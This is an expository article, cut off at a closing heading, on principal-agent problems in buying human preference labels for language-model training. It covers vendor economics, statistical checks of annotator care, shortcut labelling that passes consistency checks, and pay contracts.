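# Principal-agent problems in outsourced preference labelling: hidden effort, the limits of monitoring, and label quality

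## How preference labels are bought and what the buyer cannot see

Preference labelling is the paid work of comparing two answers from an AI model and recording which one is better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, buy these records in bulk and train new models on them. They usually buy through outside firms that find and pay the workers. The buyer receives a file of choices and cannot tell from it whether anyone read the answers before choosing.

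Buying preference labels creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do work on its behalf, and the agent knows things about the work that the principal cannot observe. Here the principal is the developer, the company that trains the model and pays for the labels. The agent is the annotator, the worker who compares the responses. Usually a third firm, the vendor, recruits, manages and pays the annotators on the developer's behalf.

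### One labelling task

Suppose a developer wants its model to give better answers to everyday legal questions. An annotator sees a prompt in which a tenant asks whether she may withhold rent because the heating has failed, along with two responses of about 300 words each. One is confident and neatly formatted. The other is more hesitant, but it mentions that the tenant may first have to give the landlord written notice. The annotator picks one, and the record of that choice is the preference label.

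Interfaces for collecting these labels vary. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on training with human feedback, reproduces an early one from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The annotator talks with the model, chooses between two candidate replies, and can add notes or rate the whole conversation. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, sometimes on a five-point scale whose midpoint is a tie. Anthropic's early project used an eight-point scale, which forces a choice because it has no midpoint, and then reduced each answer to which reply was preferred before training. Some projects also ask for a written reason, which takes the annotator more time but gives the buyer a little more to inspect.

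A preference label marks one response as better than the other, but both may be wrong. Lambert notes that models can still learn from such pairs. Developers also prefer labels on the output of their own current models, because labels on another model's output are less useful for correcting theirs. This makes labels hard to stockpile and puts the buyer under time pressure when a batch is poor.

### From the label to the trained model

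On the older of the two standard routes, the label goes into a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and puts out a single number as a score. The labels contain choices and no scores, so the developer needs a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers the first response to the second is then

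$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If the hesitant answer about the rent scores 2 and the confident one scores 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. It predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose the hesitant answer.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the scores give one response a 0.73 probability of being preferred, a label that agrees widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 1 − 0.73, or 0.27. A label that disagrees narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73, nearly three times as much. A careless click against a clear favourite therefore moves the scores more than a careful click for it.

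The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. During this training, the reward model's scores replace the annotators' judgements, on prompts that none of the annotators saw.

Direct preference training adjusts the language model on the labelled pairs themselves, without a reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation, keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the score with a measure of how much more probable the model now makes a response than it did before this stage of training. Training with or without a reward model assumes that each label is a random draw from what people really prefer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that people in the field often make this assumption without noticing. A label from someone who did not read the responses is not such a draw, but the formula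 treats it the same way.

### Who pays whom, and who sees what

Anthropic states in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it partners with "data work platforms" to engage workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model behave badly).

Lambert describes how preference data is bought from the buyer's side. The developer and vendor sign a contract and agree on instructions, a long document of priorities and corner cases. The vendor delivers data in weekly batches, and a smaller contract of around $500,000 might run for six weeks. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, while both sides are still calibrating, and hope to see the model improve by week four or five. Lambert says some vendors delivered promised data only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. His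 account draws on experience as a practitioner, not a survey, so the figures illustrate one sort of contract.

The developer buys a quantity of labels made to agreed instructions. The vendor pays annotators for their time or their finished items, and keeps the difference between what the developer pays and what the annotators receive. Mercor, a large vendor whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, passes roughly two thirds of its revenue on to contractors. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from developers of foundation models. These figures come from a financial document reported by The Information and were relayed on a Chinese technology site in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

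Mercor sells much besides preference labels, so the price of a label can't be worked out from these numbers. They do suggest that a vendor has to pay for inspection out of the remaining third, in which case every extra hour of inspection lowers its profit unless the developer can tell the difference and will pay for it. The vendor is therefore a principal that has to monitor annotators without seeing how much care they take, and also an agent of the developer, which can't see how closely the vendor monitored them.

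In the tenancy example, the annotator knows whether she read both answers. If the vendor's software logs activity, the vendor can see how long she spent on the item, how she scrolled and what she clicked. The developer sees the label and whatever part of the log the contract requires the vendor to share. An ordinary reader needs two to three minutes to read 600 words, so a choice after eight seconds is good evidence that she did not read them. Three minutes on the screen is much weaker evidence that she did, since she may have been looking at her phone. Asking for a written reason helps somewhat, but a person who has skimmed one answer can usually write a plausible sentence about it.

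### How far developers still rely on human labels

Nobody outside the developers knows how many human preference labels go into a current model. A developer can have an AI model compare two responses instead of a person, and Lambert (2026) describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. He adds that no open model has been released with its human preference data and collection methods fully published. Many new teams skip human labels because of the cost and trouble.

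The developers' own disclosures give only limited evidence of whether they still buy preference labels from people. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning (training by reward) but doesn't specify whether people or models produced it. The system card's mention of workers hired for "preference selection" is better evidence that Anthropic still pays people for this. OpenAI's disclosures are vaguer. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data created by the company and its vendors, such as experienced professionals' work on realistic office tasks, and also lists synthetic data from OpenAI's own models. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists human trainers as one source among several, and *How ChatGPT and our foundation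 models are developed* states that the company "increasingly" uses synthetic data. None of the three OpenAI documents gives a figure for human preference labels.

Vendors' growth is also a poor guide to how many comparisons they sell, because a vendor can grow quickly on other work while selling fewer comparisons. Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). But 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the data trade in China and the United States, describes demand moving away from simple labels, towards tasks, simulated working environments and the rules for scoring what a model does in them.

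An alternative to preference labels is the rubric, a list of grading criteria, often written by an expert. For the tenancy question, it might include "mentions written notice to the landlord". *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares the two, describes them as the dominant forms of supervision for tasks whose answers no program can verify. Developers and researchers also mix them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) presents a model that writes criteria for each research question, trained mainly on human preferences between reports. About 65 percent of the time, its criteria picked the report that people had preferred, while general criteria written by humans did little better than chance. Because the model learns from preference labels, careless labelling would affect its rubrics too.

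In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators write the criteria, then rules or a model score the responses against them, and an annotator checks each resulting pair. The dataset keeps only the pairs where the annotator agrees with the automatic preference. The criteria give the annotator a firmer basis for judgment than taste, but the annotator's effort is still hidden. If an annotator approved every pair without reading it, the dataset would keep them all.

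Human labelling may also be increasingly limited to the cases where labels are hardest to check. For a mathematics problem, or an instruction to begin every sentence with the letter g, a developer can build the preference pair automatically from one response that passes a test and one that fails it. That leaves people to label the pairs for which no such test exists.

### Hidden effort, hidden skill and two ways of being careless

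Hidden effort is work that the principal cannot observe directly, and economists call the problem it creates moral hazard. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model this problem for labelling as a two-move game in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The company announces how it will pay, and the annotator then decides how much care to take. She weighs the extra effort against what it earns her, so if careful and careless labels earn the same, the payment terms give her no reason to be careful.

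The argument does not depend on labellers being dishonest, although the term sounds like an accusation. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues say they do not assume bad intentions, and they list exhaustion and lack of expertise among the ordinary causes of poor labels.

Annotators can also choose wrongly because they lack expertise. An annotator may read both answers about the rent carefully and still prefer the wrong one because she does not know the law on notice. Economists treat this problem of hidden skill as adverse selection when the agent knows her own limits at the time of hiring and the principal does not. A bonus for good work may get annotators to read more carefully, but it will not teach them tenancy law. For that, the vendor has to select or train people differently. The developer cannot tell from a single bad label whether the annotator lacked effort or skill.

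Careless labelling takes different forms, which do different damage. In random labelling, the annotator chooses as if by coin flip. Formal models of the task usually assume this kind of carelessness and represent an annotator's care as one number, the share of items she labels with full attention. In shortcut labelling, the annotator follows a simple rule, such as choosing the longer response or the one with bullet points.

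Suppose two responses are so close in quality that careful annotators split evenly between them, and one label in five is careless. If the careless labels are coin flips, the recorded split stays at 50–50 and the Bradley-Terry score gap stays at zero. If the careless annotators always choose the longer response, it gets 60 percent of the labels, which gives it a score advantage of about 0.4 solely because of its length. Collecting more labels of the same kind would average out the noise from coin flips, but it would only make the reward model's estimate of the length advantage more precise.

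Lambert lists several biases that are common in preference data, including preferences for longer answers, for certain formatting, and for the response with the better opening. Attentive readers can have these biases too, so a buyer who sees a preference for longer answers in the data cannot tell from that alone whether the labellers read the responses.

### Why an image label is easier to check

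In their paper on golden questions (items with known answers, hidden among ordinary ones to test the annotator), Liu and colleagues say that quality control now relies on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts. They offer no industry survey to support this, although one of them works at Meta. Expert checks work well for older kinds of labelling. For example, a reviewer can look at a photograph of a cat that an annotator has labelled as a dog and record an error.

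Careful people can legitimately disagree about preference labels, so a reviewer can learn very little from an unexpected label about whether the annotator was careful. Suppose an annotator treats four items in five with care and chooses at random between two labels on the fifth. If careful people mislabel a photo of a cat as a dog once in a hundred times, and she answers "dog", the probability that she chose at random is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.008), or about 93 percent. If she instead compares two responses on which careful people split 70 to 30, and picks the less popular one, that probability is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.24), or about 29 percent, up from 20 percent before the reviewer saw her choice. A reviewer who shares the minority view will wrongly treat the more popular choice as a sign of carelessness.

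In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues examine four preference datasets and find that the preference is vague for most pairs in three of them. Part of that evidence comes from preference models calibrated to stand in for the population, rather than from asking many people about each pair.

Contract theorists have proposed paying for data by the accuracy of the model trained on them, which would spare the buyer from judging labels one by one. Liu and colleagues reject this for language models in the golden-questions paper, because developers pool one annotator's labels with those of many others and with labels from AI. An annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week for six weeks supplies 6,000 labels, or 1.2 percent of a pool of half a million. The result also comes late, as dozens of test scores that can move in different directions.

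A developer can judge a whole dataset by training on it. 硅星人 reports that model companies have begun to run ablations on the data they buy, comparing models trained with and without a dataset, and that they blacklist vendors whose data turn out to be poor. But to find an annotator who clicked without reading, the developer would have to retrain with each person's labels removed in turn, and the effect of removing them is probably smaller than the ordinary variation between two training runs.

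## How many labels must be checked to tell a careful worker from a careless one

A developer that cannot identify a careless annotator from the finished model has to inspect her labels instead. Inspection costs money, so the developer needs to know how many labels it must check to judge her reliably enough to act on the result. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu and colleagues) calculates this for two methods. In an expert check, a trusted reviewer labels some of the annotator's pairs and the developer counts how often they agree. In a repeat check, the annotator labels some pairs twice and the developer counts how often she agrees with herself.

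### One number for care

The calculation starts from a simple model of the annotator. She gives each pair her full attention with probability η (the Greek letter eta), and otherwise she flips a coin. This η is her commitment rate. When she does pay attention, her label is a random draw from the opinions of careful people. If p is the share of careful people who prefer the first response, then

$$P(\text{she picks the first}) = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

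Suppose p is 0.7. An annotator with η = 1 picks the first response 70 percent of the time, one with η = 0.8 picks it 66 percent of the time, and one who never reads picks it 50 percent of the time. In this model, carelessness always means labelling at random rather than using a shortcut, so it only pulls the labels towards an even split.

Liu and colleagues also assume, for convenience, that η is the same for every pair. A worker who reads short answers and skims long ones has no single η, and a reviewer who happened to inspect mostly short answers would judge her more careful than she is.

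The developer then chooses two levels of care to tell apart. Liu and colleagues use a target of 95 percent and a penalty threshold of 80 percent as an example. The developer may by mistake penalise an annotator who met the target or pass one who fell below the threshold. Inspecting more labels makes both mistakes rarer.

### Agreement with an expert

Let p_e be the probability that the expert picks the first response. The annotator and the expert agree when both pick the first or both pick the second. If they choose independently, the probability of agreement on one pair works out as

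$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Write c for the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½) over all the pairs. The expected agreement rate is then

$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

The number c combines how clear the pairs are with how closely the expert's preferences match the annotator's. It is 1 if every pair has a response that both of them would always choose. It is 0 if either of them is equally likely to choose either response in every pair, and negative if the expert tends to like what the annotator dislikes. For the photograph of a cat, where 99 careful people in 100 give the same answer and the expert is equally reliable, c is 0.96. For a pair of responses that splits careful people 70 to 30, where the expert is equally divided, c is 0.16.

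At c = 0.16, a perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert 58 percent of the time, while one who never reads anything agrees 50 percent of the time. The developer therefore has to judge how diligent an annotator is from a difference of at most eight percentage points, using a limited sample.

### Why close pairs hide carelessness

One pair that Liu and colleagues identify as hard to choose between consists of two short essays, from a public dataset called HelpSteer, that answer the question "What is the history of the bed?" Both start with simple platforms, move on to medieval canopies and end with the adjustable bed. A careful reader and someone flipping a coin will produce much the same labels on pairs like this, so even a good reviewer can learn almost nothing from those labels about how careful a worker was.

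Liu and colleagues make this precise with a lower limit on the developer's mistakes. Add together the probability of passing a careless annotator and the probability of failing a careful one. After n inspected labels, no method of judging those labels can bring the sum below

$$\frac{1}{2}\,e^{-nD}$$

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of labels from a careless annotator is from that of a careful one. On close pairs D is nearly zero, so n has to be very large before the limit drops.

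The table applies the formula to batches in which every pair is equally clear. It compares η = 1 with η = 0.8 and gives the number of labels at which the limit reaches 10 percent.

| How careful people split | Popular choice at η = 1 | Popular choice at η = 0.8 | Labels needed, at the very least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 95% | 86% | 28 |
| 90–10 | 90% | 82% | 55 |
| 70–30 | 70% | 66% | 430 |
| 60–40 | 60% | 58% | 1,900 |
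| 55–45 | 55% | 54% | 8,000 |
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

Real datasets mix clear and close pairs. Liu and colleagues found most preferences vague in three of the four datasets they studied (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback). For these three, they calculate that a developer would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator to bring the combined error down to a reasonable level. Far fewer would be enough for the fourth, Skywork, whose pairs are mostly clear. They imagine an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week and a developer who assesses her weekly. They consider it infeasible to obtain a few hundred expert labels per annotator per week, and a developer with the money for it could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

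They obtained these figures without observing any annotators. For HelpSteer they estimated p from the average of human ratings of each response, and for UltraFeedback from scores given by GPT-4. For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork they used reward models, adjusted to match the labels recorded in each dataset. That adjustment is slightly circular, because the recorded labels may themselves include careless ones. If a fifth of them were coin flips, a pair on which careful people split 90 to 10 would appear as 82 to 18. Some pairs may therefore look closer than they are, in which case fewer labels need to be checked than these figures suggest.

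The figures also greatly overstate what an expert can do, because the limit holds even for a reviewer who knows the exact value of p for every pair. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no real expert knows this, and that the limit is probably far more optimistic than anything a company could achieve.

### Agreement with oneself

The repeat check removes the expert. The developer slips duplicates of some pairs into the annotator's queue and compares her two labels. If she flipped coins, the labels match half the time. If she was careful, they should nearly always match, though she may waver. Liu and colleagues let δ (delta) stand for this wavering: a careful annotator contradicts herself with probability δ/2. The expected rate of agreement between her two labels is

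$$\eta\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{2}\right) + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

This has the same form as the expert formula, with 1 − δ in place of c, so the repeat check is more informative than the expert check whenever 1 − δ is larger than c. The repeat check also doesn't penalize an annotator for unusual tastes, since it doesn't compare her with anyone else. Liu and colleagues think δ should be small for an attentive person, and they set it at 0.02 in most of their economic calculations.

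In simulations on two of the datasets, the repeat check made fewer mistakes than the theoretical minimum for the expert check over a wide range of sample sizes. This is possible because the minimum applies to someone who sees only one label per pair, and the repeat check collects a second. But the simulated annotators followed the formula above by construction, so the simulations show how well the check works if the formula is right, not whether people behave that way.

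### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer wants to tell an annotator who is always careful (η = 1) from one who flips a coin on every fifth pair (η = 0.8). It will accept a 5 percent chance of failing the careful annotator and a 5 percent chance of passing the careless one. Let a₁ be the agreement rate it expects from the careful annotator and a₀ the rate it expects from the careless one. With the usual normal approximation, a one-sided test needs

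$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)} + \sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)}\right)}{a_1 - a_0}\right)^2$$

labels, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off 5 percent of a normal curve.

If c = 0.3 for the expert check, the careful annotator agrees with the expert 65 percent of the time and the careless one 62 percent. Telling these rates apart takes about 2,800 labels. If the annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert would have to redo all the labels from nearly three weeks of the annotator's work.

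With δ = 0.1 for the repeat check, the careful annotator agrees with herself 95 percent of the time and the careless one 86 percent. Telling them apart takes about 107 repeated pairs, which would add 11 percent to one week's work and require no expert. The developer would fail anyone who contradicted herself ten times or more.

The figure of 2,800 is higher than the earlier range of 100 to 500 partly because the theoretical minimum is loose. If careful people split 65 to 35 on every pair and the expert always picks the popular response, c is 0.3 and the minimum is about 820 labels, but the best actual test needs 2,800.

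The rest comes from counting agreements on every pair, whether or not it was clear. Suppose that 30 percent of the pairs have an obvious answer and the other 70 percent are toss-ups. Then c is still 0.3, and the agreement rates are still 65 and 62 percent. But a reviewer who knew which pairs were obvious could check only those. A careful annotator never misses an obvious pair, while one with η = 0.8 misses one in ten, so 29 obvious pairs are enough to expose her with 95 percent probability. About 100 ordinary labels would contain that many. The same c can therefore require 100 labels or 2,800, depending on whether the reviewer knows beforehand which pairs are clear. Golden questions, which Liu and colleagues took up in their follow-up paper, rely on the same reasoning.

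Error rates of 5 percent are also a bigger problem across a whole workforce. If 20 of 200 annotators have η = 0.8 and the rest are fully careful, the developer would catch 19 of the 20 but would also fail 9 of the 180 careful ones, so nearly a third of the 28 people it penalised would have done nothing wrong.

### How steady are careful people?

The advantage of the repeat check depends heavily on δ, which Liu and colleagues vary up to 0.2 in their sensitivity tests but do not measure.

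A small measurement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) points to a much higher value. Participants compared two chatbot responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, one of which drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent. They chose the same response 74 percent of the time when they had originally called it "much better" and 59 percent of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their model because they found the slight ones too unstable.

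If all ten were paying full attention, a match rate of 68 percent means δ = 0.64. That is probably too high for a forced-choice task, because participants could also answer "about the same", and switching from a preference to a tie counted as a mismatch. If every mismatch had been such a switch, and a forced choice had sent half of them back to the original side, the match rate would have been 84 percent and δ would be 0.32. The repeat check in the worked example would then need about 360 repeated pairs. At δ = 0.64 it would need about 1,900, which is not much better than the expert check.

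Ten people and 75 comparisons are too few to settle the value of δ, and some participants may have been careless, which would make δ look larger than it is. The difference between strong and slight preferences still matters, because Liu and colleagues see the repeat check as having an advantage in that its accuracy depends on δ and not on how close the pairs are. If people waver more on close pairs, as seems likely, δ itself depends on closeness, and the repeat check has part of the same problem as the expert check.

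People can also be consistent in their own judgments while disagreeing with one another, which is the situation the repeat check is meant for. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable, but agreement between annotators was much weaker, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). However, similarity ratings may be easier to repeat consistently than preferences.

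Even if the developer knew the average δ exactly, it could not separate η from δ for any one person, because the agreement rate depends on the product η(1 − δ). An annotator with η = 0.8 and δ = 0.1 agrees with herself 86 percent of the time. So does a fully careful annotator who is often undecided and has δ = 0.28, and no number of repeats will tell the two apart. The expert check has the same weakness, because a difference in tastes lowers c just as carelessness lowers η.

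Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets collected for training from human feedback. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers report that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction rather than being random. They also argue that many people answer such questions without a settled opinion. If so, some of the removed annotators may have been reading attentively. A developer that dismisses annotators for inconsistency may therefore change the harm verdicts in its data as well as the amount of noise.

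The repeat formula also assumes that an annotator is either careful both times she sees a pair or careless both times. If she instead decides afresh each time, both labels are careful in only 64 percent of cases at η = 0.8, and with δ = 0.1 she agrees with herself 79 percent of the time instead of 86. The lower agreement makes her carelessness easier to detect, but a developer that used the formula to estimate her commitment rate would get 0.64 instead of 0.8 and treat her as far more careless than she is.

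### The annotator who always picks the longer response

Suppose an annotator never reads anything and always picks the longer response. She will make the same choice whenever a pair is repeated, so her agreement with herself is 100 percent, compared with 95 percent for the careful annotator in the worked example. Using the formula, the developer concludes that her commitment rate is 1.

An annotator who takes the shortcut on only some pairs also does better on the check the less she reads. If she reads a share η of the pairs and picks the longer response on the rest, her expected agreement with herself is 1 − ηδ/2, which rises as η falls.

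Liu and colleagues do not model such a person, since they assume that careless labels are always coin flips. The closest they come is a remark in an appendix that a careless annotator is easier to detect if her labels follow a more predictable "fixed pattern". But that remark concerns the theoretical limit on the expert check, whereas a fixed pattern lets her pass a repeat check.

This matters more if annotators know about the repeats. An annotator who flips coins will fail the check, while one who follows a rule, such as one based on length, will pass with hardly more effort. Annotators who want to save time therefore have good reason to switch from coins to a rule, and a bonus for consistency would also pay them to switch. Collecting more labels averages out coin flips but not a length rule, so the developer could end up with worse data than before it started checking.

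Economists met a similar difficulty earlier in peer prediction, where there is no known right answer and a worker's pay depends on how well her reports match those of other workers. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) considers workers who can skip the evaluation and report a signal that takes little effort, such as a number calculated mechanically from an item's description. If all the workers report that signal, their reports match even though none of them has evaluated the item. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, checking some reports against the truth requires less access to the truth when used alone than when combined with peer prediction.

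*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) points out that the proof relies on a strong assumption, that different workers' low-effort signals match perfectly. It still considers the criticism potentially very strong, because low-effort signals exist in many real settings, and it describes later schemes that try to withstand them, including one that pays the more diligent workers for correctly predicting what the less diligent will report. The assumption is more plausible for repeat checks, because one worker only has to use the same shortcut each time, while two strangers may not choose the same one.

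Developers have some defences. Reversing the order of the responses, as in the similarity study, exposes anyone who always clicks on the left, because she will contradict herself on every repeat. It does not expose anyone who always picks the longer response, because she will pick the same one in either order. A developer could also treat perfect consistency as a warning sign. With δ = 0.1, a careful annotator would complete 107 repeats without a contradiction only about four times in a thousand. But annotators who know about this check can occasionally contradict themselves on purpose, and because δ varies from person to person, the check would also cast suspicion on a careful annotator who is unusually decisive.

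The expert check does better against this annotator, but it can still miss her. Because she always picks the longer response, her agreement with the expert equals the share of pairs on which the expert also prefers that one. If that share is 60 percent and c is 0.3, the formula puts her commitment rate at 0.67, although she has read nothing. If the expert has a mild preference for length and the share is 65 percent, the check can't distinguish her from someone who reads everything.

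### Who checks the expert?

Liu and colleagues raise this question when they discuss the cost of expert labels but leave it open. The developer cannot observe the expert's work either, so everything said about the annotator also applies to the expert.

If the expert is careless and flips a coin on one pair in five, c in the formula is multiplied by 0.8. In the worked example, c falls from 0.3 to 0.24, and the number of labels needed rises from 2,800 to about 4,500. If the developer doesn't notice the expert's carelessness, it will also misjudge every careful annotator, which is worse than the extra cost. A fully careful annotator now agrees with the expert only 62 percent of the time, which is the rate the developer expects from someone with η = 0.8. Checking more labels makes the developer more confident in this mistaken judgment.

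An expert can also err in the opposite direction and make annotators look more accurate than they are. The formula holds only if she labels each pair without being influenced by the annotator's choice. If the software shows her that choice to confirm, she can approve every label without reading the responses, and every annotator then looks perfect. Hiding the annotator's label removes this temptation, but the expert then has to read both responses from the beginning, which is the most expensive way to run the check.

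## Paying for care that cannot be observed

A check changes an annotator's behaviour only if something she wants depends on the result. Usually that is money, but the developer cannot observe her care, so it can tie her pay only to her score. Liu and colleagues take the expert check and the repeat check as given and calculate what the developer loses because it sees only the score.

### If the developer could see care

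They measure the loss against an ideal case, which economists call the first-best. Here the developer observes the annotator's commitment rate η and pays for it directly. It still has to pay enough for her to take the job, and more care costs her more effort. It therefore aims for the level of care

$$\eta^* = \arg\max_{\eta}\; \mu(\eta) - G^{-1}\big(E(\eta) + U_0\big)$$

where μ(η) is what labels of that quality are worth to the developer, E(η) is the annotator's cost of effort, and U₀ is the satisfaction she would get by turning the job down. The function G converts money into satisfaction, so G⁻¹ gives the lowest pay at which she accepts.

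Suppose that a week of labelling with care η, measured as a fraction, costs the annotator effort worth $150η², and that she could earn $300 elsewhere. If each percentage point of care is worth $2.73 to the developer, it should ask for 91 percent care, because each further point would cost more than that. It pays her $424, of which $124 covers her effort. So even a developer that could observe her care perfectly would accept some carelessness.

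A developer that sees only the score has to let pay depend partly on luck. Liu and colleagues assume that annotators are risk-averse, meaning that they value an uncertain payment less than a certain one of the same average size. The developer therefore has to pay them more on average to make up the difference, and this extra cost rises as pay varies more by luck. The extra cost roughly equals the shortfall from the ideal case.

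### A bonus for passing

The simplest scheme pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the annotator passes the check. Suppose the developer repeats 100 pairs and pays a $200 bonus if her two labels match on at least 86 of them. The developer expects that score from someone with η = 0.8, if a fully careful person contradicts herself on 5 percent of repeats. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she considers only her average pay when choosing her effort. She then does best by labelling 91 percent of the pairs carefully. She fails about 4 percent of the time, and reducing that risk further is not worth the extra effort.

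Now suppose the developer checks 1,000 repeats and keeps the pass mark at 86 percent. She would be almost certain to pass at 91 percent care, so her best choice falls to 85 percent, with about a 1 percent chance of failing. With 10,000 repeats it falls to 82 percent. The developer gets less care by checking more, because a more precise check lets her safely go closer to the pass mark.

In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues identify this response as the reason ordinary statistics is too optimistic here. If the annotator's care were fixed above the level needed to pass, her chance of failing would shrink exponentially as the number of checked items grew. But she sees the terms before she chooses how much care to take, and she uses the added precision from more checks to save effort.

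The developer can hold her at 91 percent by raising the pass mark to about 89 percent for 1,000 repeats. The mark has to be close enough to her expected score that a small cut in care would noticeably raise her risk of failing, so an annotator who does exactly what the developer wants will still sometimes fail. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the ideal case shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checked items.

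### Pay that rises with the score

The developer could instead pay a fixed amount for each percentage point of agreement. In the example, a rate of about $6 a point makes 91 percent care her best choice, because at that level one more point of care raises her expected agreement by 0.45 points, which earns her $2.73, the same amount it costs her. This scheme has no pass mark, and a little more care earns the same reward at every level of care.

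The table compares the two schemes when both keep her at 91 percent care. The last two columns give the standard deviation of her weekly pay, which measures how much it varies by luck.

| Repeats checked | Pass mark | Chance that she fails | Variation in pay with the bonus | Variation with pay per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 4% | $38 | $17 |
| 1,000 | 89% | 1% | $20 | $5.50 |

The cost of risk grows with the square of these amounts. With ten times as much checking, that cost falls to a tenth under pay per point, but only to slightly less than a third with the bonus. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall under pay per point, which economists call linear pay, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no contract can make it shrink faster. Their proof concerns only rates, so another contract could still do better than linear pay by a constant factor.

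The quality of the check matters as much as the number of items. Both results depend on n multiplied by the Fisher information, which measures how much one checked item reveals about her care:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2\eta^2}$$

Here c measures how informative the check is, and it equals 1 − δ for the repeat check (0.9 in this example). For an expert check on fairly close pairs, c might be 0.3. Agreement with the expert depends so weakly on care that the developer would have to pay $18 a point instead of $6. With 100 checked labels, the labeller's weekly pay would vary by about $87 instead of $17. The developer would need 25 times as many expert checks to make her pay as steady as it is with repeat checks.

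The repeat check is weak against shortcuts, so pay based on it can reward them. At $6 a point, an annotator who always picks the longer response would earn $55 a week more than the careful annotator and also save effort worth $124. A bonus with a high pass mark has the same fault, but pay per point also rewards the last few points of consistency, which a careful person can seldom reach. Liu and colleagues tested their contracts only in theory and simulation.

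### If there are only a few levels of care

In an earlier paper, *Monitoring with Rich Data*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023) reach a contrasting result for an agent who chooses from a fixed menu of actions. They find that a two-level wage approaches the ideal case exponentially fast as the data grow, which is as fast as any contract can, and that linear pay is far slower.

Suppose the annotator has only two choices, to treat every pair with care or to treat four in five with care. Her expected agreement with herself is then 95 or 86 percent. The developer can set the pass mark just above 86 percent, and a careful annotator is very unlikely to score that low. By the formula that Frick and colleagues derive, once the number of repeats is large, each further 100 divides a careful annotator's risk of failing by roughly 350. She can't use the extra precision to save a little effort, because her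 only way to save effort lowers her expected agreement to just below the pass mark.

They also find that the developer should set the pass mark as low as it can without making carelessness worthwhile. With plenty of data, the main waste comes from failing people who did the work, and a higher mark fails more of them. Frick and colleagues cite a survey in which firms with bonus schemes most often reported paying the bonus to between 75 and 100 percent of their workers.

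The result that applies depends on what the annotator is deciding. Liu and colleagues consider it more natural to treat care as continuous, since a worker can always skim one more pair in a hundred. That is plausible for someone who gets tired towards the end of a shift. But a worker who decides whether to read the responses at all, or to paste them into a chatbot and copy its answer, is choosing between a few distinct options, which is closer to the menu. A lenient bonus should work well against these shortcuts but poorly against gradual skimming.

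Both models fix the number of checks in advance. Georgiadis and Szentes (2020), in *Optimal Monitoring Design*, let the principal buy evidence piece by piece at a constant price. The principal's best policy is to keep buying evidence until it crosses an upper or a lower threshold, then pay one of two wages. A developer that pays a reviewer by the hour is in a similar position. It can stop checking an annotator early if the labels are clearly good, and use the time saved to check annotators whose work is in doubt. A bonus suits this way of checking because it also creates two possible wages.

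### What the contract results assume

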